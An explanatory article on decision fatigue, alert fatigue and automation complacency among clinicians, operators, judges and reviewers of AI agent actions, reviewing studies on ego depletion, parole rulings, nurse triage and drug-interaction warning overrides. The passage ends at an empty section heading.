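# Decision fatigue and complacency in people who work with computerised decision systems

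## What are decision fatigue and complacency?

Decision fatigue is a proposed decline in the effort or quality of a person's decisions after they have made many in a row. Complacency is a drop in attention in someone who has come to expect that nothing will go wrong. Both ideas come up often in discussions of computerised decision systems, which are software that makes, recommends, flags or structures decisions that people must answer, monitor, carry out or approve.

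A doctor near the end of a clinic renews a prescription, and a warning appears on the screen that the drug may interact with another the patient takes. It is the fortieth warning of the day, and the patient has taken both drugs for six years without trouble. The doctor closes it in under a second, without reading to the end.

An operator sits at a screen showing the pressures and temperatures of a chemical plant. The control software has kept them all within limits for months. The operator glances at the numbers now and then, but would probably miss a wrong one.

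The doctor and the operator have both stopped giving the computer their full attention. But one explanation probably doesn't fit both, because the doctor had too much to answer and the operator had nothing to answer. It is also unclear whether the doctor did anything wrong.

### Four jobs that software leaves to people

The doctor has to respond to the system's warnings. Overriding the system means dismissing a warning or departing from a recommendation. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) points out that many overrides are justified, because the clinician often knows something about the patient that the software does not hold. The danger is that the clinician will also dismiss the one warning that matters. Alert fatigue is the usual name for a declining response to warnings, including valid ones, among people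 who receive many of them. A hospital worker quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) compared the work to a game of whack-a-mole.

The operator's job is monitoring, and attention can fail in two ways that are easily confused. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detecting rare signals that sets in within a single watch. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little to catch its failures, typically because the system has a record of working. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* links complacency to very reliable systems, whose operators come to underestimate the chance of an error. A well-rested operator can still be complacent, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have seen complacency in experts as well as novices.

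A third job is following a script. An insurance clerk enters the facts of a claim, the software lays out the steps, and the clerk carries them out. The risk is that the clerk correctly applies a rule to a case its writer did not foresee. The clerk may have every fact needed to recognise the exception and still miss it, because the procedure has no step for reviewing the case.

People who approve a system's output can fail by rubber-stamping it, which means approving it without checking. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to reorganise some files. Before each risky step, the agent shows an approval prompt, which asks the programmer to permit the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session and who switch on a setting that allows every action.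 The paper attributes this to decision fatigue. However, it also reports that the prompts show a command but not what it will do to the files, so even a rested user could not have judged many of them.

Automation bias also does much of its harm during approval. It means following a computer's advice, or taking its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of looking for evidence oneself. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, call it "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the computer missed it. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich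 Manzey, explains both by how people divide their attention.

Organisations often rely on people in these jobs to notice and correct a system's errors. This safeguard, called human oversight, does little if the person has stopped checking the system's output. One proposed remedy is cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they rely on a computer, for example by having them record their own judgement first.

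### Why people dismiss warnings but accept recommendations

Inattention looks different from one job to another. A doctor who has stopped reading the software's prompts rejects them, while a programmer who has stopped reading them accepts them. Both may be doing whatever gets the prompt out of the way, even though the doctor seems distrustful and the programmer gullible. The doctor has already chosen the drug, and closing the prompt lets that choice stand. The programmer wants the task to continue, and pressing "allow" lets it continue. An operator doesn't have to respond at all.

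If this is right, which way people err depends largely on which answer the designer has made easy. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) gives an example from outside computing work, in which German car buyers became more likely to accept the default options after a long series of choices about their Audi. If the prescribing software cancelled the order at one click and required a typed reason to go ahead, the same doctor, just as inattentive, might well start to obey the warnings.

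Experience, like convenience, encourages the quick answer, which has usually been right because most of the doctor's warnings have been false and most of the programmer's prompts have been harmless. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) uses two terms from earlier work by Joachim Meyer: compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means holding back while it stays silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that these terms describe behaviour without implying anything about its cause. The same person can show very low compliance and very high reliance towards the same system, and arithmetic shows why that can be reasonable.

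### What a warning is worth

Take 1,000 cases, of which 10 are dangerous. The software flags 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No warning | 1 | 891 | 892 |

Of the 108 warnings, 9 are true. That is about 8%, a figure that statisticians call the positive predictive value:

true warnings ÷ (true warnings + false warnings) = 9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 0.08

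The software is right far more often when it gives no warning than when it gives one. Without a warning, the case is harmless 891 times out of 892 (99.9%). A person who learns from experience will therefore come to doubt the warnings and assume that cases without one are harmless.

The high share of false warnings in this example comes mostly from the low base rate, meaning how common the danger is before anyone consults the software. The software itself is reasonably good at its task. If 100 of the 1,000 cases were dangerous, it would give 90 true warnings and 90 false ones, so half of its warnings would be right. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), by Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, makes the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive detector with few false alarms will mostly warn of crashes that were not going to happen.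 Better engineering helps, but the improvement has to be large. With 10 dangerous cases in 1,000, the software would have to cut its false flags from 10% of harmless cases to about 1% before roughly half of its warnings were true.

Whether the doctor should answer such warnings depends on how much harm a missed danger does compared with a needless check. Answering all 108 catches nine dangers and leads to 99 needless checks, or eleven for each danger. The doctor should therefore answer every warning if missing a danger does more than eleven times the harm of a needless check, and ignore every warning if it does less. Answering only some of them is never better, provided that the warnings all look alike and the doctor knows nothing else about the case.

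People often take a middle course anyway. Manzey and colleagues describe a habit called probability matching, in which people answer about the same share of alarms as they believe to be true. Here that would mean answering one warning in twelve, and someone who picked those warnings at random would catch, on average, fewer than one of the nine real dangers. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against other information. The doctor in the opening scene had six years of the patient's history to check, but may not have consulted it in that one second.

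### Tired, habituated or sensible?

There are, then, at least three explanations for the fortieth box.

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards less effortful decisions as the mental burden of deciding builds up. *Clinical decision fatigue as a reversible state* (Petrocchi, Gabutti and Grignoli, 2026) adds that it develops over hours within a shift and lifts with rest, unlike burnout, which is chronic. Researchers still dispute whether decision fatigue exists as a distinct effect, and they have seldom measured it directly. *Clinical decision fatigue* (Grignoli, Manoni and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on doctors and found one study that did.

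Or the doctor may have habituated. Habituation is an involuntary weakening of the response to a repeated signal, and it can occur without tiredness. The standard definition, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, rules out fatigue of the senses or muscles as the cause. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) argue from brain scans that habituated computer users may fail to notice a warning at all, rather than notice it and decide to carry on.

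Or the doctor may be sensibly choosing to ignore signals that are usually wrong. A doctor who closes every box is right eleven times out of twelve, on the figures above.

All three produce the same click. They differ in what makes the response fall and in what brings it back.

| Explanation | What drives the response down | After a rest | When the warning looks new | When more of the warnings are true |
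|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Decisions of any kind since the last rest | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low late in the shift |
| Habituation | Exposures to the same signal | Recovers in part | Recovers | Changes little at first |
| Sensible choice | Experience of false warnings | Stays low | Recovers briefly, if at all | Rises as people learn of the change |

Changing how the warning looks is the best of these tests for telling habituation from tiredness. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, which reports work on rats, calls this kind of test a litmus test because if a changed stimulus restores the response, the animal was not worn out. Vance and colleagues saw something similar in people, who stayed more attentive when the warning's appearance kept changing.

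Recovery after a night's sleep is weak evidence for distinguishing tiredness from habituation, because sleep relieves tiredness and also undoes some habituation. Comparing people's responses to the first warning of each morning over several weeks is more useful. If tiredness is the only cause, responses should start each day at about the same level. If people are habituating, that starting level should fall over time, since a day without warnings restored only part of the lost attention in Vance and colleagues' experiment. The level should also fall if people increasingly and correctly believe that most warnings are false, so the morning test can't identify the cause on its own.

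A decline over the day can also have causes other than fatigue. If a clinic books its simple cases for the afternoon, its doctors will make quicker and less elaborate decisions then, which will look like fatigue in the records. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, raise this concern about many published studies. A fair test needs cases that arrive in an order unrelated to their difficulty.

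Reviewers can tell whether a doctor's overrides are sensible only by checking afterwards which warnings were valid. A doctor who dismisses the false warnings and stops at the valid ones is using judgement, even if the dismissals are quick. A doctor who also dismisses valid warnings has either failed to pay attention or given up on the warnings altogether, and the other tests are needed to tell which.

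The phrase "alert fatigue" does not specify which of these explanations applies. Ancker and colleagues found it used to mean either desensitisation, which is close to habituation, or overload, where a person has more to sort through than time or mental capacity allows. Overload can happen even to a well-rested person early in the day. It calls for fewer useless warnings, while desensitisation calls for changing how warnings look. The related term "alarm fatigue" is no clearer. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025) looked for a common definition in the medical literature but could only list shared themes.

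Approvals are just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that human reviewers of code written by AI agents approve more and comment less as they gain experience. A rising approval rate could mean that the reviewers have learned to trust the agent for good reason, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against assuming this, because people may also keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. Complacency in monitoring is hard to establish because it means checking less often than the system warrants, so somebody has to work out how often the plant operator should check. Missing a failure does not prove complacency, because someone who checks at a reasonable rate will occasionally miss one.

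### Two claims

People who criticise this kind of work tend to make two claims. One is that overwhelming workflows cause decision fatigue. This is true only if people's decisions get worse as they make more of them, while the cases stay equally difficult and the warnings don't become less accurate. A high override rate isn't enough to show this, because even a rested, careful doctor would often override the software in the example above.

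The other claim is that the drudgery of following mechanical rules causes complacency. The usual definition of automation complacency covers people who watch a machine do the work, but the insurance clerk does the work by hand, one prescribed step after another. Findings about pilots and autopilots may therefore not carry over. A proper test would have to show that clerks who follow a script miss exceptions they would have caught without it, and that they miss them because their attention is dulled. Clerks who notice an exception but apply the rule anyway, for fear of a reprimand, are not complacent in this sense.

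## Does making many decisions wear down judgement?

The claim that a long run of decisions makes judgement worse grew out of a theory about willpower. In the late 1990s psychologists proposed that self-control draws on a limited store, which runs down with use and refills with rest. They called this running down ego depletion. In one early experiment, people who had resisted eating chocolate gave up sooner on a difficult problem than people who had not. Making choices seemed to drain the same store, because people who had made a series of choices between consumer products tolerated less pain afterwards.

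According to this theory, a doctor who faces forty warnings in a day has less self-control for the last one than for the first, regardless of what the last one is about.

### Ego depletion in the laboratory

The early results looked strong. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *No Effect of Ego Depletion on Risk Taking*, describe a first meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of other studies, which combined 198 tests and found a medium-to-large effect. But pooling published results tends to exaggerate an effect if researchers leave their failures in a drawer. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, cites estimates that try to correct for this, and they run from −0.10 to 0.25 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much scores on a task ordinarily vary, and psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.)

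In 2016 Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis published a much larger test. Twenty-three laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,142 people, following a plan they had registered in advance. Glöckner reports the effect as 0.04 standard deviations, which is not significantly different from zero.

Defenders of the theory replied that the experiment had not depleted anyone. In the original version of the task, participants first get into the habit of marking every letter "e", then have to hold back under a more complicated rule. The 2016 version left out the first phase, so participants had no habit to resist. The complaint is reasonable, and later multi-laboratory replications have not settled the matter. According to Koppel and colleagues, some found no effect and others found small effects in the predicted direction.

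Koppel and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 1,716 people in total, and restored the missing phase in the largest. People who did the demanding version of a task found it harder, and in the two larger experiments they reported more fatigue. They then chose between safe and risky gambles for money in much the same way as everyone else. Apparently, people can feel more tired without choosing differently, at least after a short task. However, a laboratory session doesn't represent a working day well, and the theory is famous largely because of evidence from outside the laboratory.

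### The parole judges

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made in Israeli parole hearings on 50 days. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and stopped twice to eat. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After the meal, the rate returned to about 65%.

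Danziger and colleagues suggested that the judges were mentally depleted and fell back on the easiest answer. Refusing a request left the prisoner's situation as it was, and nearly half of the refusals only postponed the decision. Refusals also took less work. They averaged 5.2 minutes, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, which also had written verdicts almost twice as long.

When Danziger and colleagues put both the number of cases and the minutes elapsed into one analysis, only the number of cases predicted refusals. This fits the idea that making decisions wears people out, rather than the passage of time. However, the two rise together so closely that the analysis can't separate their effects with much confidence. The researchers also did not measure the judges' mental state, and they could not distinguish the benefit of food from the benefit of rest because every break included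 a meal.

Of 16 parole board members who answered a survey, 15 thought the order of cases made no difference, and none identified the pattern in the data.

The size of the effect should have raised more suspicion than it did. Glöckner converts the fall into 1.96 standard deviations, roughly fifty times the estimate from the 23 laboratories. A gap that wide suggests that something other than depletion contributed to the fall, even though a day of real hearings may well exhaust people more than a letter-hunting task does.

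### How a schedule can look like fatigue

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard proposed one possible explanation within months. They interviewed lawyers, a parole judge, and prison and court staff, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each session the prisoners without lawyers usually went last. In their data, those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. The success rate would therefore fall during a session even if the judge never tired.

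Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner points out that they did not report whether it had become smaller. But by the critics' figures, lawyers can't be the whole explanation. If every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and every one at the end had none, the rate would fall by only 20 percentage points, while the reported fall was more than 60.

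Glöckner found a subtler problem. Suppose a judge has an hour before lunch, prefers not to start a case that will overrun, and can roughly estimate a case's length from the thickness of its file. Favourable rulings take longer, so the cases the judge leaves until after lunch will more often end in release.

He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling, and gave them to an imaginary judge who made no mistakes and never got tired. With 15 minutes left, almost any case would fit. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that the judge could still start is then

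(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

or about 13%, down from 36%. The simulated judge produced a steep decline towards the end of each session, and a high rate at the start of the next, when the long cases came up.

The original analysis made this worse by leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session, to avoid drawing conclusions from very few observations. But the case that runs into the lunch break is more likely to be long, and so more likely to be favourable. In the simulations, dropping those cases produced a fall of about 15 points even when the judge had no idea how long the next case would take.

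Glöckner estimates that scheduling could account for a fall of between 15 and 45 percentage points, but he does not claim that it explains everything. His imaginary judge starts each session at about 45% rather than 65%. The high rate at the start of the day is also hard to explain, because judges are unlikely to hold long cases over from the previous afternoon.

Two of the original researchers have since studied new data from the same parole boards. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings and kept the cases at the end of each session. The rate of granting parole fell from 60% to around 30% over a session, whether or not the prisoner had a lawyer. They tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that time management was the main cause. They also found that early release made prisoners less likely to return to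 prison, so the extra refusals late in a session don't look like better judgement.

This is fairly good evidence that a prisoner's place in the queue mattered, though about half as much as the famous graph suggested. It is much weaker evidence of decision fatigue. Meier and colleagues list hunger, mood and general tiredness as other possible causes, and note that a study of asylum judges found the reverse pattern, with earlier applicants less likely to succeed.

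### Falling back on habit

The idea of decision fatigue does not need a store of willpower. Economists have a different account, called rational inattention, in which paying attention is costly and people spend it where it is worth the effort. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that a person who makes the best of this trade-off will choose option i with a probability proportional to

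p_i · exp(v_i/λ)

Here p_i is how often the person chooses option i across all cases, v_i is the payoff from option i in the case at hand, and λ measures how much effort attention takes. The probability of choosing option i in that case is this quantity divided by its sum over all the options.

A hypothetical nurse gives one standard answer 80% of the time, but in one case a less usual answer would be better by 2 units. At λ = 1, the unusual answer gets a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and the standard one gets 0.8, so the probability of choosing the better answer is 1.48 ÷ 2.28, or about 65%. If fatigue makes attention twice as demanding (λ = 2), the weight of the unusual answer drops to 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54, and the probability falls to about 40%. As λ rises further, the probability approaches 20%, which is how often the nurse would give that answer without looking at the case.

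This calculation keeps the habit fixed at 80%, but in the full model the habit changes too. If the standard answer is the better one, again by 2 units, in 73% of cases, the best policy at λ = 1 is to give it 80% of the time. At λ = 2 the best policy is to give it more than 99% of the time, and the nurse will choose the unusual answer in fewer than 2% of the cases that call for it. A modest rise in the effort that attention takes can therefore turn a flexible expert into someone who gives nearly everyone the same answer. Patients with unusual problems would be worse off, even though the nurse would be using limited effort sensibly.

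The theory makes a prediction that researchers can test without measuring willpower. As people tire, they should move towards their own most common answer.

### Tired and fresh nurses

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* tested this prediction at 1177, a Swedish telephone service where nurses advise callers on any medical problem. They rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". The work is hard and repetitive, with about 21 calls in a typical shift and only a few minutes between them.

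The researchers first explored 203,100 older calls to find fair comparisons. They then wrote down their hypotheses and analysis rules, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. Setting the plan in advance matters because almost any change over a day can be interpreted as fatigue after the fact. Earlier studies had counted more prescriptions for antibiotics and opioids, and fewer operations, as signs of fatigue.

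They registered two hypotheses. The first was that tired nurses would more often give their own most common rating for a given type of complaint. The second was that tired nurses would give higher ratings on average, since sending a caller to a doctor is the safe choice when a nurse doesn't want to investigate further.

The main comparison used 9,648 calls from the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls. Nurses on the afternoon shift had been there for just over half an hour and had taken about four. Both groups answered the same queue at the same time, and the system assigned callers to nurses more or less at random, so any difference in their ratings should come from the nurses and not from the patients. A second comparison used 3,794 calls from busy runs just before and just after a break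 of 8 to 40 minutes.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of being tired | 95% interval | How much likelier the data are under no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Nurse's usual rating | Odds × 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | About 67 times |
| End of shift against start | Urgency | +0.05 standard deviations | −0.002 to 0.102 | About 22 times |
| Before a break against after | Nurse's usual rating | Odds × 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | About 26 times |
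| Before a break against after | Urgency | −0.04 standard deviations | −0.103 to 0.020 | About 48 times |

None of the four tests supported decision fatigue, and the estimates around breaks were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The last column gives Bayes factors, which compare the probability of the data under two hypotheses. In every test, the data were at least 22 times more likely if tiredness had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

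Those ratios are less decisive than they sound. A Bayes factor depends on which effects the rival hypothesis allows, and the researchers allowed an extremely wide range, in which a change of ten steps on the five-step scale would not have been unusual. Data from a small but real effect fit "no effect" far better than they fit a hypothesis that broad. If the rival hypothesis had allowed only small effects, of around a fifth of a step, the urgency ratings at the end of the shift would not have clearly favoured either hypothesis.

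The intervals are a better guide. They are consistent with tired nurses rating calls as slightly more urgent, and the best estimate is equivalent to rating one call in fourteen a single step higher. They rule out effects close to the size of those in earlier research. Two of the same researchers, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, had previously reported that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled about 40% of their first patients for an operation and about 20% of their last. The team designed the Swedish study to detect an effect half that size, and the data exclude an effect of even that smaller size.

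The study has limits that matter when applying it to other work. The nurses used decision-support software that guided them through the caller's symptoms, and the researchers had no record of how the nurses used it. Such software might keep fatigue from impairing a nurse's judgement, in which case people who work without it could fare worse. The researchers also didn't ask the nurses how tired they felt, but inferred fatigue from hours and calls. They treated gaps between calls as breaks, though the nurses may have spent some of them on paperwork.

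The study also measured the quality of judgement only indirectly. It did not check the nurses' ratings against what turned out to be wrong with the callers, and a nurse's average rating can stay the same while the nurse rates more callers too high and more too low. The study does show that tired nurses did not fall back on habit or caution to any great extent, although most accounts of decision fatigue predict they would.

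### Why the time of day misleads

The same calls would have looked like convincing evidence of decision fatigue if the researchers had used the usual method of plotting decisions against time of day. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight.

The likely reason is that different people call at different hours. For example, ordinary clinics close in the evening, and a caller with a mild complaint may wait until they open. If 15 of every 100 morning callers need immediate help, and 25 of the milder callers stay away at night, the proportion needing immediate help rises from 15% to 20% (15 in 75), even though the nurses are judging exactly as before. Call order was flawed as a measure of fatigue for the same reason. The highest ratings became more common as afternoon and night shifts went on, but not as morning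 shifts did, which is odd if the cause is the number of calls a nurse has taken.

This makes the rest of the medical literature hard to interpret. Maier and colleagues searched eight databases and found 82 relevant papers, 72 of them quantitative. In those papers, 45% of the tests for decision fatigue showed a significant effect, in areas including diagnosis, prescribing and the ordering of medical tests.

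Chance alone would give a significant result in about 5% of tests, so something else is producing these patterns. But time of day can produce them without fatigue, and will do so repeatedly wherever the mix of patients changes over the day. A count of this kind also gives a large, careful study the same weight as a small, loose one. Maier and colleagues found that the studies defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately. One well-designed study of nurses in one country can't overturn all 72, and some kinds of work may tire people in ways that telephone advice does not. Still, the nurse study deserves more weight than any single study that used time of day to measure fatigue.

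### Busy or tired?

There is better evidence that being busy changes decisions. In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) used 76,001 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, to study what happens to a patient's care when the doctor has a lot else to think about.

The researchers first predicted how demanding each patient would be, using only what the hospital knew before a doctor got involved, such as the main complaint, the vital signs and the triage nurse's score. They then measured a doctor's cognitive load at every moment of a shift by adding up the predicted demands of the doctor's other patients over the previous 90 minutes. This load rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with the next patient. The researchers compared each doctor with the same doctor at quieter times.

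Under a heavy load, doctors ordered more tests but chose them less carefully. In the busiest fifth of moments, they placed 19% more orders for the 25 most common tests than in the least busy fifth, and 16% fewer orders for rarer tests. Orders for medication, which need less thought, did not change.

Matějka co-wrote the explanation, which is related to the rational-inattention model. A doctor can narrow down a diagnosis by thinking or by ordering tests, and in the model each step of thinking or testing halves the range of possibilities. A doctor who thinks for three steps before ordering a test has cut the range to an eighth and can pick one that suits this patient. A doctor who thinks for only one step still has half the range left and orders a test that suits most patients. Load makes thinking harder but doesn't make tests harder to order, so busy doctors think less and order more tests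 instead.

Busy doctors also play safe by admitting more patients to hospital. A doctor was 28% more likely to admit the same kind of patient when the doctor's load was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth. This figure is less reliable than the ones about tests because it uses the doctor's peak load during the visit. A longer visit is more likely to include a busy spell, and sicker patients may well stay longer. However, Handel and colleagues found that the extra patients busy doctors admitted were healthier than the patients doctors usually admit, as would be expected if busy doctors were too cautious.

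This study and the Swedish one measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable. Load is what a person has to deal with at a given moment. It drops when the other patients go home, whereas decision fatigue should remain when the room is quiet. Handel and colleagues accounted for the load earlier in the shift and the time of day so that their results would reflect the current rush. Andersson and colleagues compared tired and fresh nurses who faced the same queue, one caller at a time, and differed mainly in how much work they had already done.

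Both results can therefore be true. A doctor may judge poorly in the first hour of a shift because six patients need attention at once, and a nurse may judge the twenty-sixth caller about as well as the fourth. Neither study tested whether a sudden rush harms judgement more after a long day, and neither covered repeated warnings or approval prompts, which people may also respond to less as they recur.

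## What happens when software gives more warnings than people can weigh?

The Swedish nurses dealt with a new caller each time, but a doctor who prescribes by computer often sees the same warning repeatedly, about the same drugs and sometimes the same patient. The doctor may start to answer it carelessly even if a long shift does not impair their judgement in general. How often the warning returns depends on the rules that trigger it.

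### How a prescribing system produces a warning

When a doctor enters a drug and a dose, the software checks the drug against every other drug on the patient's record before the order goes through. It looks up each pair in a database of known interactions, which usually grades them by severity. If a pair reaches the grade the hospital has chosen, a box appears describing the danger. The doctor can then change the order or override the warning, though many systems require the doctor to pick a reason for the override from a menu.

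When a doctor prescribes another drug to a patient who already takes ten, the software has ten new pairs to check. If one pair in twenty had a warning in the database, about 40% of new prescriptions for that patient would trigger at least one warning (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Most rules for drug-interaction warnings are based on pairs of drugs and take little account of the patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a study of a large teaching hospital, traced false warnings to two faults. The software left out facts about the patient, such as the QTc, a heart-trace measurement that helps doctors judge whether a drug is likely to disturb the heart's rhythm. It also searched too long a period, so it could pair a new drug with one the patient had already stopped. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced 49.8% of the warnings.

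Between 2019 and 2021, a prescribing system gave 38,409 warnings in its "very severe" category alone, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they found something to recommend in just 3.2% of cases.

A hospital could narrow the rules that trigger warnings, but the software would then miss some real dangers. If a patient is harmed, a hospital's decision to switch off a warning is probably harder to defend than a doctor's decision to ignore one.

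### What an override means

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings. They put the overall override rate at 79.8% (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. This probably reflects differences in how researchers chose and judged the warnings, as well as differences between doctors. Only five of the 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes, so despite plenty of evidence that doctors dismiss warnings, there is very little on how often this harms patients.

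As the example of the fortieth warning showed, a careful doctor will dismiss most warnings if most of them are false. But a doctor can also override a warning and still take its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 warnings at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27.1%, the doctor promised to adjust the dose as recommended. If the doctors did as they said, they followed the advice for about 63% of all the warnings, including those they did not override.

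People who chose "will monitor" as their reason for overriding a warning may not have been honest, since it is easy to click. The menus of override reasons don't help much either. AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety website, describes a study of ten clinical sites that found 177 different override reasons, many of which had nothing to do with drug interactions.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, judged afterwards whether clinicians had overridden warnings appropriately at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. They randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Of these 496 overrides, 338 (68.2%) were appropriate, so a high override rate alone is not enough to identify the most fatigued clinicians.

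Among the other 158, the combination raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, in 34 and the risk of heart damage in 26. AHRQ PSNet also reports a study of antibiotic prescriptions in which overridden warnings were associated with dosing errors, and many of the overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms.

### Testing overload against desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues studied why clinicians dismiss warnings, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians saw 99,649 patients in 430,803 visits. The software gave them 326,203 drug warnings and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening.

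If overload is why clinicians reject alerts, they are likely to accept fewer when they have more work, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more alerts that carry no new information. The researchers counted repeated alerts as a stand-in for uninformative ones, because they could not read a million alerts to judge each one. They defined a repeat as the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats.

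If desensitisation is the problem, clinicians should respond well to a new alert at first and then less and less.

The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. The table shows how that rate changed with each measure, after the researchers accounted for the others.

| Increase in | Acceptance rate multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit, by one | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
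| Share of reminders that were repeats, by five percentage points | 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| Average number of types of illness per patient, by one | 0.49 | 0.23 to 1.03 |
| Visits per year, by 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 to 1.02 |

If extra reminders really cause the fall in acceptance shown in the first row, adding a reminder can reduce the total number that a clinician accepts. Suppose a clinician accepts 30% of reminders when there is one per visit. The rate drops to 21% with two, 14.7% with three and 10.3% with four. The number accepted per visit therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.42 to 0.44, then falls to 0.41, because the fourth reminder lowers acceptance of the other three by more than it adds. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit.

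However, ignoring reminders could also increase both their number and the share of repeats, because a reminder about a vaccine, for example, may come back at the next visit if the clinician ignores it. The study compared clinicians with one another and did not change how many reminders anyone received, so it can't show which is the cause and which is the effect.

Drug warnings showed a similar but weaker pattern with repeats. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so acceptance had little room to fall further. Clinicians who overrode a drug warning went on to override 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 58.4% for those who accepted the first one. Some of this gap may come from differences between clinicians, but it would also be expected if clinicians had made up their minds about a patient and saw no reason to reconsider.

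The amount of work made no clear difference. That isn't strong evidence against tiredness, because visits per year measure a clinician's total work at the network, and a part-time doctor with few visits in a year can still be exhausted by the end of a day.

The test of desensitisation was small, covering 46 clinicians and only six new reminders that ran for long enough and reached enough people to be analysed. One of the six, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak followed by a fall. Ancker and colleagues suspect this was because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Two others rose slowly and then declined, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

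This counts against the idea that clinicians respond well to each new alert at first and then less over time. It is weaker evidence on whether they had grown used to alerts in general. They were already receiving about 4,000 reminders a year, so a new one may have seemed no different from the others even on its first day. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for research did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

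One result fits neither explanation well. Nurse practitioners were about four and a half times as likely as doctors to accept a drug warning, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely and have had less training in pharmacology. If so, part of what looks like fatigue in doctors may be confidence in their knowledge of drugs.

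### Many overrides from few alerts

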